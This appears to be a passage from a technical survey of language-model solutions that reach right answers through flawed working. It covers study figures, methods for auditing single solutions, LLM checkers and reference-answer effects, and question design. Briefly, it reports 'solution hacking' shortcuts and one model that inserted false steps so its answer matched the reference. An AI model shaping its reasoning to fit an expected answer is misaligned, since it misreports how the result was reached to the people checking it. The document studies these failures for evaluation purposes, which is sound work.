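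They compared problems where the model's solution jumped to the right value without a valid derivation, which they call a "Miracle Step", with problems where it produced other kinds of false positive. The right answer was among the 64 candidates for 83% of the Miracle Step problems and 63% of the others.

Across the four sets of problems in the study, the model's candidates included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems. Random guessing would do much worse, even with 64 guesses. Answers in the AIME, one of the competitions in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

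The gap between 83% and 63% fits the idea that the model jumped to an answer it could already reach. It does not prove this, because the researchers did not change the model's access to the answer to see whether the jumps disappeared. The two groups also contain different problems, and easier problems, or ones with more predictable answers, could produce both more jumps and more successful guesses. Mang and colleagues argue that memory is a likely contributor, but they also list these alternatives and describe the link as correlational.

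The probe also reveals little about a single solution. Suppose an auditor thinks a jump and another kind of false positive are equally likely. Finding the right answer among the 64 candidates raises the probability of a jump only to 57%, and not finding it lowers the probability to 31%. A failed probe doesn't rule out a return, because the model may need some of its written steps to recalculate the value.

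### Deciding about one solution

The second false step is the best place to start, because the auditor needs only the text to examine it. If they can also run the model, they can do more tests.

1. Look for a common mistake that turns the previous line into the second false one. If one fits exactly, treat the case as compensating errors for now. If none fits and the new value is right, treat it as a silent correction.
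2. Check whether the right value, or the numbers needed to recalculate it, appear earlier in the text. If they do, a return is more plausible.
3. Continue the solution at least 20 times from just after the first wrong line. Compare the share of right answers with the share that chance slips would produce in a calculation of that kind.
4. Change the numbers in the question, insert the same kind of first error and repeat the test. If the model still recovers without a recognisable second mistake, it is probably recalculating. If it recovers only with the original numbers, memory or chance is more likely.

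The answer with no working should count for less than any of these.

Sometimes none of these checks identifies the cause. In the problem about Jo's book, the change from −30 pages to 30 could be a dropped minus sign or a silent correction. Trying new numbers doesn't help, because dropping the sign always repairs a subtraction done the wrong way round. Continuations don't help either, because a habit of ignoring minus signs would restore the right value as reliably as recalculation would. In such cases, the auditor should record a second departure of unknown cause and still count the solution as a false positive.

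## How often right answers rest on slips: the measurements

Most slips lead to a wrong answer, so a solution with the right answer is less likely than average to contain one. How much less likely depends on two rates. Let s be the share of all solutions that contain a slip, and m the share of those solutions that still end on the right answer. If every solution without a slip is right, then sm of all solutions are right with a slip and 1 − s are right without one. Slips therefore lie behind this share of the right answers:

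sm / (sm + 1 − s).

| Solutions with a slip (s) | Right answers with a slip if m = 5% | Right answers with a slip if m = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.55% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 31% | 82% |

The share of right answers that contain slips grows much faster than s. With m at 5%, a ninefold rise in s, from 10% of solutions to 90%, makes that share 56 times as large, because few sound solutions remain. A harder set of questions will therefore produce more right answers with slips, even if a solution with a slip is no more likely to reach the right answer.

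The value of m depends on the kind of answer required. For example, rounding to two decimals hides about half of all slips in the third decimal, while requiring an exact total hides very few slips.

The formula also assumes that only slips cause wrong answers. If the model chose a wrong method in half of its slip-free solutions and got those wrong, half as many right answers would come from sound working, and the 0.55% in the table would become 1.1%.

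### 237 solutions to hard physics questions

Yeadon and colleagues collected data from which both rates can be calculated. Their 79 questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that current models still often get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once, in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. The researchers planted no errors. All three models now have stronger successors.

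The researchers started from 228 physics questions and kept only those that had no images, had an exact answer that is hard to guess, and required several steps of physical reasoning. That left 99. They used 9 of these for a pilot study and dropped 11 that were badly posed or had more than one defensible answer, leaving 79. They also judged 16 of the 99 reference answers to be wrong or unphysical, and corrected the answers for 14 of the 79 remaining questions. Those 14 questions account for 42 solutions, so an unchecked answer key could have considerably distorted the count of right answers.

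Each solution was labelled for whether its final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first to contain a false claim. Missing proofs and plausible but unsupported claims did not count as errors. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged those labels and produced its own, and Claude then gave a final verdict. The lead author combined the results and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

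| What the labellers had to decide | Physicists and models agreed | Pairs of people agreed in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Does the working contain an error? | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first error? | 51.4% | 43.4% |

The second row matters most for counting false positives. The two sides disagreed about whether there was an error in about one solution in five, but only one in ten was finally labelled as having a right answer and an error. The size of that group therefore depends heavily on how the lead author settled the disagreements, and he decided the label himself in 16 of its 24 cases. The labelling also drew on the reference answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with right answers. GPT-5.5 helped to label the solutions and had written a third of them.

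The final labels were:

| Final answer | No error in the working | Error in the working |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong | 0 | 83 |

Here s is 107/237, or 45%, and m is 24/107, or 22%. The formula gives 24/154, so 15.6% of the right answers had an error in the working. If the solutions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 22%.

### What the 24 errors did

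Any false statement counts as one of these errors, so s and m cover more than slips. The researchers sorted the 24 by the role each error played in the solution.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Share of the 154 right answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an exploratory branch, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 | 5.2% | The model states that a matrix has rank 1, then several steps later calculates the correct rank, d |
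| In a side claim | 7 | 4.5% | The model misdescribes a wave's phase when the question asks for its amplitude |
| Numerical or algebraic, with no effect on the result | 7 | 4.5% | The same extra factor appears in two parts of the calculation and cancels |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 | 1.3% | The model argues about an amplitude when the question asks about a frequency |

The last group consists of the lucky solutions about the violin mute and the eigenvalues below 14, neither of which involves arithmetic slips cancelling out.

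Two cases in 237 is 0.8%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 3%. That interval is for independent solutions, but each question has three solutions, and a question that allows one lucky answer may well allow another. In the worst case, either all three solutions to a question would be lucky or none would, so the data would be equivalent to only 79 independent solutions and the interval would widen to about 0.1% to 6%. The two lucky solutions were to different questions, which suggests that the true uncertainty is closer to the narrower interval.

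The labels mark the first false statement in a solution, even if a later one matters more. In an example from the annotators' instructions, step 2 gives the height of a fall as 2R instead of R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer, but the correct label is step 2. Likewise, a solution with the right answer and a harmless first error could contain a more serious error later.

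### Faults in competition solutions

Mang and colleagues studied a much weaker model on easier questions. Their Qwen3-4B, trained only on final answers, solved 170 competition problems four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways faulty working had led to right answers, and the researchers refined it using comments from four PhD students who examined the solutions. The result was six categories with 131 labels.

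| Category | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An unsound method happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The model tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The right value appears without a valid derivation | 21 |
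| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and it turns out to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The answer does not depend on the error | 15 |

Neglected preconditions, overgeneralizations and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 labels. In most of these cases, something is missing from the argument, but every line may be true. Yeadon and colleagues would not have counted such a gap.

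Neither of the two categories that sound like compensating errors matches them. The list's example of a numerical coincidence is the digit trick with 16/64, not a pair of slips. The instructions for the checking model add another example, in which a solver gets a probability of 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22, but the question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 for both fractions. The final answer is therefore right even though nothing later in the working cancels the error.

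The paper groups compensating errors with other kinds under outcome irrelevance and doesn't count them separately, so anywhere from none to all of those 15 cases could be compensating errors. A few more could be among the 22 coincidences.

### Leading models of 2025

The same researchers then tested four stronger models on 32 questions. They chose questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only with false positives. Each model answered each question once, in September 2025, and people checked the working.

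| Model | Right answers | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 26 | 11 | 42.3% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% |

The choice of questions almost certainly raises these shares, because the set consists of problems where faulty working can reach the right answer and leaves out every problem that the small model ever solved soundly. The shares show that strong models can fail in this way, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens on ordinary questions. The difference between GPT-5 (interval about 5% to 31%) and o4-mini (30% to 67%) is probably real, but the samples are too small to rank the two models in between.

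The annotators also found that o4-mini often wrote very brief working, which was hard to judge and may have inflated the model's figure.

Few of the failures that Mang and colleagues describe are slips. On a geometry question about four points on a line, all the models overlooked other possible orders of the points. On another question, Gemini and Claude found that a pattern repeated once and assumed it would always repeat. GPT-5 ignored the case where a denominator is zero. Only o4-mini's mistake in substituting a variable sounds like a slip.

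### Two measurements from 2024

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, collected 3,400 solutions from twelve open models in the Qwen and LLaMA families. Mathematicians at doctoral level marked the earliest error in each. The researchers reported how many of the right answers had an error in the working:

| Question set | Level | Right answers | With an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
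| GSM8K | School | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

These shares use a broad definition of error that covers wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. The annotators did not record the type of each error, so nobody can tell from the data how many of the 259 errors were slips.

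The shares may be too low because of how the researchers handled disagreement between annotators. They kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five gave the same verdict, and they discarded about 30%. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the solutions that ended up labelled sound, but on only 48% of those labelled faulty. Faulty solutions were therefore probably discarded more often than sound ones.

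A much simpler experiment comes closer to counting only slips. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, gave Llama-3-8B two whole numbers x and y below 100,000 and asked for 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y. The model got the first right 80% of the time, the second 98% and the third 42%. In 1.2% of samples, an intermediate value was wrong but the final answer was right.

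Since 42% of the final answers were right, the 1.2% is about 2.9% of the right answers. The accuracy figures also give an estimate of m. At least one of the two products was wrong in 20% to 22% of samples, so between 5% and 6% of those samples still ended on the right sum.

### Shortcuts without a false step

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures "solution hacking", a different problem in which a model reaches the right answer by guessing, searching or enumerating when the question calls for a derivation. An automatic judge found it in 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers, depending on the model. The share was 21% for GPT-5.5, one of the three models in the physics study, and 11% for Kimi K3.

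A solution can count as hacked even if everything in it is true. One question asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until one set gave the right product. The researchers object that this replaces the intended number theory with a search. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so finding six consecutive primes with that product proves the answer, and an auditor looking for slips would pass the solution.

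The researchers treat their shares as lower bounds because the judge caught only 61% of the hacked solutions that experts had identified. But their figures also imply that about a third of the judge's flags in that sample were wrong, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | Solutions by | What the study counts | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three frontier models, 2026 | Any false statement | 15.6% | Right answers |
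| Yeadon and colleagues | The same three | A lucky answer with no valid argument | 0.8% | All solutions |
| Ren and colleagues | Frontier models, 2026 | A shortcut in place of a derivation | 8.2–44.1% | Right answers |
| Mang and colleagues | Four leading models, 2025 | Errors and gaps in the argument | 13.8–48.0% | Right answers to 32 selected questions |
| Zheng and colleagues | Twelve open models, 2024 | Errors and missing justifications | 3.5–51.8% | Right answers |
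| Ton and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 2024 | A wrong intermediate value | 1.2% | All solutions |

The definition of a false positive can change the measured rate more than tenfold. The physics study counts 24 false positives among its 154 right answers, or about 16%. Mang and colleagues' rule for openly corrected errors would remove up to 8 of them, lowering the rate to as little as about 10%. Wang and colleagues' more lenient rule would leave between 2 and 9, or 1.3% to 5.8%, depending on how an annotator applied it. The figures under both rules are estimates, because the physics labels record only the first error in each solution.

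The choice of rule matters even more for models that write long working. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), Lee, Agarwal and colleagues divided such working into small units and traced which earlier units each one depended on. QwQ-32B's solutions to AIME competition problems averaged 456 units. If each unit independently had a 1% chance of being false, 99% of solutions that long would contain at least one false unit. Counting the solutions with any false statement would then give almost no information about whether the answers were sound. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models did not use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer.

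Difficulty has a large effect within each study, where the definition stays the same. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the share rises from 3.5% to 51.8%. In Ren and colleagues' study, it rises from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The human labels that Mang and colleagues used to test their checking model show a similar pattern. Across two versions of Qwen3-4B, 14% of the right answers on MATH were false positives, compared with 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC (an easier competition than AIME) and 53% on OlympiadBench.

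The selection formula explains part of this rise, since harder questions produce more errors and fewer sound solutions. But harder questions also require longer arguments, which leave more room for gaps, and a definition that includes missing justifications counts those gaps too. The published shares don't show how much each effect contributes.

The choice of model has a less consistent effect than difficulty. Zheng and colleagues saw no model with a notably higher rate than the others, while difficulty raised the rate for all twelve. The four leading models of 2025 differed much more. A stronger model should make fewer slips, which lowers s, but it may also be better at returning to the right value without noting the slip, which raises m. Its share of right answers with errors could therefore rise or fall.

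The percentage also depends on the total used. The 24 physics solutions are 15.6% of the right answers, 10.1% of all solutions and 22.4% of the solutions with an error. The last figure estimates m only because the researchers kept the models' natural mix of right and wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues deliberately collected equal numbers of each, so their results don't estimate how often a faulty solution still reaches the right answer, even though 259 of their 759 faulty Omni-MATH solutions (34%) did.

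### What the figures say about cancelling pairs

None of these studies reports compensating errors separately, but three of them give an upper limit on how common such errors could have been in their samples.

In the physics study, any cancelling pairs should be among the seven numerical or algebraic errors that did not affect the result. One of the seven is the extra factor that appeared twice. The paper does not describe the other six, and some of them may be single errors that made no difference. Between 1 and 7 of the 154 right answers (0.6% to 4.5%) therefore depended on errors that cancelled. Allowing for chance in the sample, the upper limit could be as high as 9%.

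For Qwen3-4B, the 15 cases of outcome irrelevance suggest a similar limit. Annotators testing the checker labelled 403 right answers from this version of the model. If the 131 labels come from roughly the same solutions, the 15 cases are about 4% of the right answers, and only some of them are cancelling pairs. The limit is not strict, because some cancelling pairs may be among the coincidences.

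The arithmetic experiment gives about 2.9%, and in those cases the model must have departed from correct working a second time. The final answer is the sum of two products, so if exactly one product is wrong, adding them correctly gives a wrong total. In one printed sample, x is 51,290 and y is 90,718. The model wrote 3x as 153,770 instead of 153,870, and 2y correctly as 181,436. It then added them correctly and got 335,206, which is 100 too low. To reach the right answer, 335,306, it would have had to make an addition error of exactly 100 in the other direction.

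Chance could account for the whole 2.9%. Even when both products were right, the model got the sum wrong almost half the time. Suppose that every slip, in a product or in the sum, is a carry that is one too high or one too low in one of five positions, and that these ten slips are equally likely. A slip in the sum would then cancel one in a product 10% of the time, so about 5% of the solutions with a wrong product would still reach the right answer, close to the 5% to 6% in the data.

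But if the wrong digit could take any value, cancellation would be far rarer, and most of the cases would have to be silent corrections. The paper doesn't print these cases. Even seeing all three lines might not show which happened, because a model that recalculated 3x + 2y from the numbers in the question would write the same final line as one whose slips cancelled.

None of these limits carries over to other kinds of question, such as long products of signs, which none of the studies reports separately.

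Counting cancelling slips directly would mean applying the carry-forward test to every right answer with a wrong value in its working, then continuing each solution many times from that value to separate cancelling slips from silent corrections. If cancelling slips produced 1% of right answers, measuring that rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 right answers, roughly ten times as many as the physics study had.

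## Using models to find errors behind right answers

Physicists and two language models labelled the 237 physics solutions, with a final round of adjudication. Few graders have the resources for that, so many use a language model as a *checker*, which reads a solution and either passes it or flags an error.

Anyone setting up a checker has to decide whether to show it the whole solution or one step at a time, whether to give it the reference answer, and whether to write general instructions or ones specific to the problem.

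### Scoring a checker

A checker can miss errors or raise false alarms, and the usual measures weight these failures differently. The table shows how two crude rules score on these measures for the physics solutions, of which 107 contain an error and 130 do not. Neither rule involves reading the working. One flags a solution only if its final answer is wrong, and the other flags every solution.

| Measure | Meaning | Flag wrong answers | Flag everything |
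|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of faulty solutions flagged | 83/107 = 77.6% | 100% |
| Specificity | Share of sound solutions passed | 130/130 = 100% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | 0.888 | 0.500 |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 83/83 = 100% | 107/237 = 45.1% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.874 | 0.622 |

Random guessing has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The first rule scores 0.888 even though it misses all 24 right answers that have an error in their working. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight language models as checkers. Without the reference answer, the best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored lower than the rule, at 0.844.

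A high overall score is weak evidence that a checker can find errors behind right answers. Showing that it can requires measuring its specificity and, separately, its recall on solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer.

### What the reference answer adds

The eight checkers ranged from Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak model, to Fable 5. They read each complete solution and had to name the first false step. Yeadon and colleagues varied what the checkers knew about the answer:

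- They had no reference answer.
- They had the reference answer, but the prompt described it as unverified.
- They had the reference answer, certified as correct, with a warning that a right answer can follow a false step.
- They gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the certified answer and could revise.

| Average over the eight checkers | No answer | Unverified | Certified | Certified after a first verdict |
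|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
| Faulty solutions with the first error located exactly | 26.1% | 29.1% | 37.9% | 41.8% |
| Recall on right answers with an error | 52% | 49% | 44% | 49% |

The last row combines the recall figures that the researchers give for each kind of error.

Certifying the answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, but the gain in recall came from solutions with wrong answers, where recall rose by 0.299. A checker can detect that such a solution contains an error just by comparing its answer with the certified one. With the certified answer, Qwen3-32B caught 96.2% of these solutions and Fable 5 caught 98.8%, despite very different balanced accuracies without it (0.528 and 0.844).

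For solutions with a right answer but an error in the working, recall changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030). The interval includes zero, so this doesn't establish a decline, but there is no sign of an improvement. Among all right-answer solutions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.586 to 0.597. The checkers passed more solutions whose answer matched the reference, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

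The errors closest to cancelling slips are the seven numerical or algebraic ones that left the result unchanged. The checkers flagged 57% of those solutions when they weren't given the answer and 55% when they were. Without the answer, they also flagged about a third of sound solutions, so they may have caught some of the flawed ones by luck.

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on about 2,530 solutions to college-level questions in mathematics, science and engineering. All the checkers had the reference answer. The paper reports how eight of them did on solutions with a right answer and a flawed derivation. CompassVerifier-32B, a model built to compare final answers, judged 4.7% of these correctly, and the general-purpose GPT-OSS-120B judged 45.9% correctly. Their overall accuracies were much closer, at 73.3% and 81.6%. The percentages for the flawed derivations fit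 a subset of 429 solutions, about 17% of the benchmark, so a checker can ignore the working and still score well overall.

These results probably understate how well such checkers do on ordinary solutions. The researchers kept only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B gave inconsistent judgments across eight attempts, so a result near 50% for that model is unsurprising.

A reference answer helps much more when a model is judging the answer itself. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) includes an exploratory test on 500 pairs of answers to factual questions, each with one correct answer. Giving a model the reference answer raised its balanced accuracy at spotting made-up answers from 0.645 to 0.919.

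### When the reference answer is false

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the checkers false reference answers. For each of 82 solutions with wrong answers, they labelled the solution's own answer as correct. The working stayed the same, but the share of solutions the checkers flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 38.9 points lower than with no reference.

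Even strong checkers flagged far fewer of these solutions when given the false reference. Fable 5's rate fell from 83.3% without a reference to 19.2% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

The researchers also gave the checkers 50 sound solutions, each with a false reference answer. The flagging rate rose by 58.0 points. In 165 of the 199 new flags, the checker blamed a step before the conclusion, although the working was labelled correct.

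When a trustworthy reference confirms a solution's answer, a checker should drop some of its weaker suspicions about the working. In this collection, 107 solutions are faulty and 130 are sound. All the sound solutions reach the right answer, but only 24 of the faulty ones do. A checker that doesn't know whether the answer is right should believe there is an error if the suspicious evidence is more than 130/107, or 1.2, times as likely in a faulty solution as in a sound one. Once it knows the answer is right, that threshold rises to 130/24, or 5.4.

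A checker should not drop a definite error when it sees a reference answer, because 0.22 × 0.51 is not 0.1112 whatever the final answer is. In 177 cases, a checker had located the first error exactly without a reference. The checkers passed only 2 of these solutions when given the true reference, but 98 when given a false reference that matched the wrong answer.

False reference answers also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 when they reviewed the physics questions. When a model reproduces one of them, its wrong conclusion appears to have official support, as in the experiment.

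An earlier study with the same lead author, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), found similar behaviour in marking. A false reference solution made all five models less accurate on structured questions, and in the most extreme cases, all five gave zero to a fully correct response.

However, models don't always defer to a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones, and many models disregarded a reference that conflicted with what they had learned. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can recall a familiar fact but has no learned answer to a hard physics problem.

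### Judging first and seeing the answer second

The physics results support a procedure in which the checker commits to a verdict before it sees the answer:

1. Give the checker the question and the solution without the reference answer. Store its verdict, the first false step it names and its reason.
2. Reveal the reference answer, let the checker revise, and store the second verdict separately.
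3. If the final answer is wrong, use the second verdict to look for the error.
4. If the final answer is right, recompute every line flagged in the first verdict, even if the checker has withdrawn the flag.
5. Report recall and specificity for right-answer solutions separately from the overall score.

Step 4 matters because seeing the answer makes checkers withdraw good flags as well as bad ones. Yeadon and colleagues compared showing checkers the answer with only asking them to reconsider. Showing it raised the withdrawal rate by 41 percentage points for flags on sound solutions, an improvement, but also by 19 points for flags on solutions with a right answer and an error in the working. The checkers seldom made up for this with new flags. Among solutions they had first passed, they flagged 93.8% of those with a wrong answer, but only 18.0% of those with a right answer and an error.

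The procedure needs two calls to the model instead of one, and someone has to examine the flags. At the average rates, a checker's first verdicts on the 154 right answers would include about 45 false alarms and 12 or 13 real errors. A strong checker would raise far fewer false alarms, about five at Fable 5's specificity of 96.1%.

Repeating the check on a sample with a deliberately false reference shows how much the checker relies on the reference. If the checker's verdict on the same working changes, its score partly measures agreement with the reference.

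### Checking one step at a time

A checker that sees only part of a solution may examine each line more closely, but it has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a sound step with probability q, independently each time, a sound solution with n steps gets at least one flag with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 3%, that is 26% for 10 steps and 60% for 30.

Yeadon and colleagues tested the checkers by showing them one new step at a time, along with the earlier steps but none of the later ones. Average balanced accuracy was 0.614, down from 0.637 with whole solutions, and the checkers located the first error exactly in 19.6% of faulty solutions, down from 26.1%. Most of the extra false alarms came from weak checkers. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of sound solutions, while Fable 5 flagged about 3%.

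The method also takes more computation. A ten-step solution needs ten calls, and each call repeats the earlier steps. If the steps are equally long, the checker reads 55 steps' worth of text instead of 10.

Showing the model the whole solution once and asking for a verdict on every step takes less compute. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with asking only for the first error, using 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, with 1,860 steps labelled by mathematicians. Step-by-step verdicts raised GPT-5's score for finding the first error from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. But the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6, so both prompts are worth trying on the chosen checker.

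These scores are "balanced F1", which combines recall and specificity in the way ordinary F1 combines recall and precision, so a low value for either one pulls the score down sharply. A checker that passes 95% of sound steps and catches 10% of faulty ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.525 but a balanced F1 of only 0.18, or 18 on the scale used here. Many weak checkers in the study similarly passed almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B scored 18.4 for verdicts on individual steps, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5.

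Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, so a checker looking for errors that cancel out needs different instructions.

Scores for step-level checking have not risen with every new model. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used GPT-5.4 with a different prompt on the same benchmark and got 83.9, slightly below GPT-5's 85.8. Because both the prompt and the model changed, this small drop is weak evidence about the effect of either.

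In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, language models tended to report errors too early in a solution, while *process reward models*, which are trained to score individual steps, tended to overlook errors. The language models were generally worst at detecting computational errors, so it makes sense to recompute the arithmetic with code and use a model to check the steps that code can't test.

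Ren and colleagues tried a step-level checker on 117 solutions that had the right answer and used no shortcut. It flagged 53.0% of them for local slips. Some of those slips may have been real, because a solution can avoid shortcuts and still contain a mistake. Either way, a person would have to review more than half of the solutions.

Unusual but valid working can also cause false alarms. To solve 3(x − 2) + 4 = 13, someone could start by dividing every term by 3, which gives x − 2 + 4/3 = 13/3. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested checkers on linear equations and found that models that did well on standard solutions often failed on valid alternatives, especially when they had to find the first error. Taking a majority vote among several verdicts could make this worse, because the verdicts shared the same mistake.

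Pandit and colleagues also found that taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B made no meaningful difference. Letting the model reason for longer before a single verdict raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9.

### Proposing errors and then testing them

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that uses one model call to look for possible errors and other calls to test whether each one is real. OSVerify divides a solution into two parts and then divides those again, which gives up to seven pieces including the whole. It searches each piece for errors, with the full solution as context. A validator then classifies each proposed error 16 times as unreal, minor or substantial, and the system rejects the solution if enough of the verdicts on any one error are "substantial".

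The researchers compared this with asking the same model, gpt-oss-120b, for 16 verdicts on the whole solution. They allowed each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. None of the checkers had a reference solution.

| Invalid solutions rejected | 16 whole-solution verdicts | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
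| Research-level problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same solutions they tested on, so results on new solutions could be worse. OSVerify also makes many calls, with 16 checks for every proposed error. Even so, it rejected more invalid research-level solutions than voting did when both used the same amount of text.

OSVerify discards minor errors, which suits a reviewer who wants to know whether a proof holds. Someone looking for errors behind right answers should keep them, because the right answer may make a masked or immaterial error look minor.

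With stronger models, OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

### Criteria written for one problem

A checker can also get problem-specific help, such as a full worked solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this on student and model solutions with wrong answers. A worked solution raised GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the first error from 54.5% to 63.6% on school problems and from 39.3% to 43.7% on competition problems.

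The two solutions often use different methods or steps, which makes them hard to compare. The researchers therefore had each model use the worked solution to write a corrected version of the faulty solution, keeping the faulty solution's method. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy further, to 64.6% and 49.4%.

One model, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, did much worse with this help, falling from 45.0% to 19.1% on the school problems. When it wrote its corrected version, it often left the first error in place and added false steps later so that the final answer matched the reference.

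Another option is a rubric, a list of what a sound solution to the problem must contain. Mang and colleagues compared three small checkers at finding false positives:

| Checker | How it judges | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a process reward model | Scores the steps and the whole solution | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-4B with a prompt | Looks for six general types of false positive | 0.549 |
| Rubric model, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base | Gives a mark out of 10 using a rubric for the problem | 0.693 |

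The rubric model's marks helped identify false positives but weren't fully reliable. Of the solutions it scored 0, 98.2% were false positives, as were 17.6% of those it scored 10. Its advantage may not come only from the rubrics, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote them and marked the training examples. The researchers say they can't fully separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the stronger model.

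Mang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, without rubrics. They gave it the reference answer and a description of each type of false positive, including errors that cancel, then compared its verdicts on 859 solutions with those of human experts.

| | Gemini flagged an error | Gemini passed the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Experts found an error | 295 | 9 |
| Experts found no error | 93 | 462 |

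Their reported F1 of 0.90 measures how well Gemini identified *sound* solutions. For finding faulty ones, its recall is 97.0% (295/304), its precision is 76.0% (295/388), and its F1 is 0.85. By the researchers' own counts, about one flag in four was a false alarm, although they write that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations.

The figures of 0.90 and 0.85 can't be compared directly with the rubric model's 0.693, because the tests used different samples and the researchers set the rubric model's passing mark at the value that gave the best result.

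F1 also depends on how common errors are. Experts found errors in 35% of the 859 solutions. If 10% of solutions had errors and Gemini's recall and specificity stayed the same, its F1 would fall from 0.85 to 0.56. Its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.90, because that measure doesn't depend on the share of solutions with errors.

Gemini's recall of 97.0% is also far above the eight checkers' average of 44% in the physics study, although all of them had the reference answer. The physics solutions came from much stronger models, and most of the errors behind their right answers were harmless. Gemini was checking arguments from a 4-billion-parameter model, which often had large gaps, and Gemini had a more specific prompt. The two studies can't show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

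If 100 of 1,000 solutions with right answers had faulty working, Gemini, at its current rates, would flag about 248 solutions, of which 97 would have real errors and 151 would be false alarms. People would have to read about a quarter of the solutions instead of all of them, and would miss about three of the faulty ones.

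## Setting questions and answer checks that expose slips

An evaluator who has no time to audit derivations can still make slips show up in the final answer. A slip shows up if it changes the requested answer by more than the tolerance, so the question setter can ask for more of the result or tighten the tolerance. Both options have a drawback, usually that the grader rejects more solutions with sound working.

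### Exact answers and how setters shorten them

If a question requires an exact answer, rounding can't hide a slip like the wrong product 0.1112. But the grader must then treat 7/22 and 14/44 as equal, and it will reject a sound solution that ends in a good approximation.

Competition setters often turn the answer into a whole number to avoid equivalent forms, but this can hide errors. In the example from Mang and colleagues, 9/20 passed for 7/22 because the question asked for m + n, the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both. In lowest terms, 14 fractions between 0 and 1 have that sum. Asking for 100m + n instead would distinguish 9/20 (920) from 7/22 (722), but it would add a line of arithmetic that the model could get wrong.

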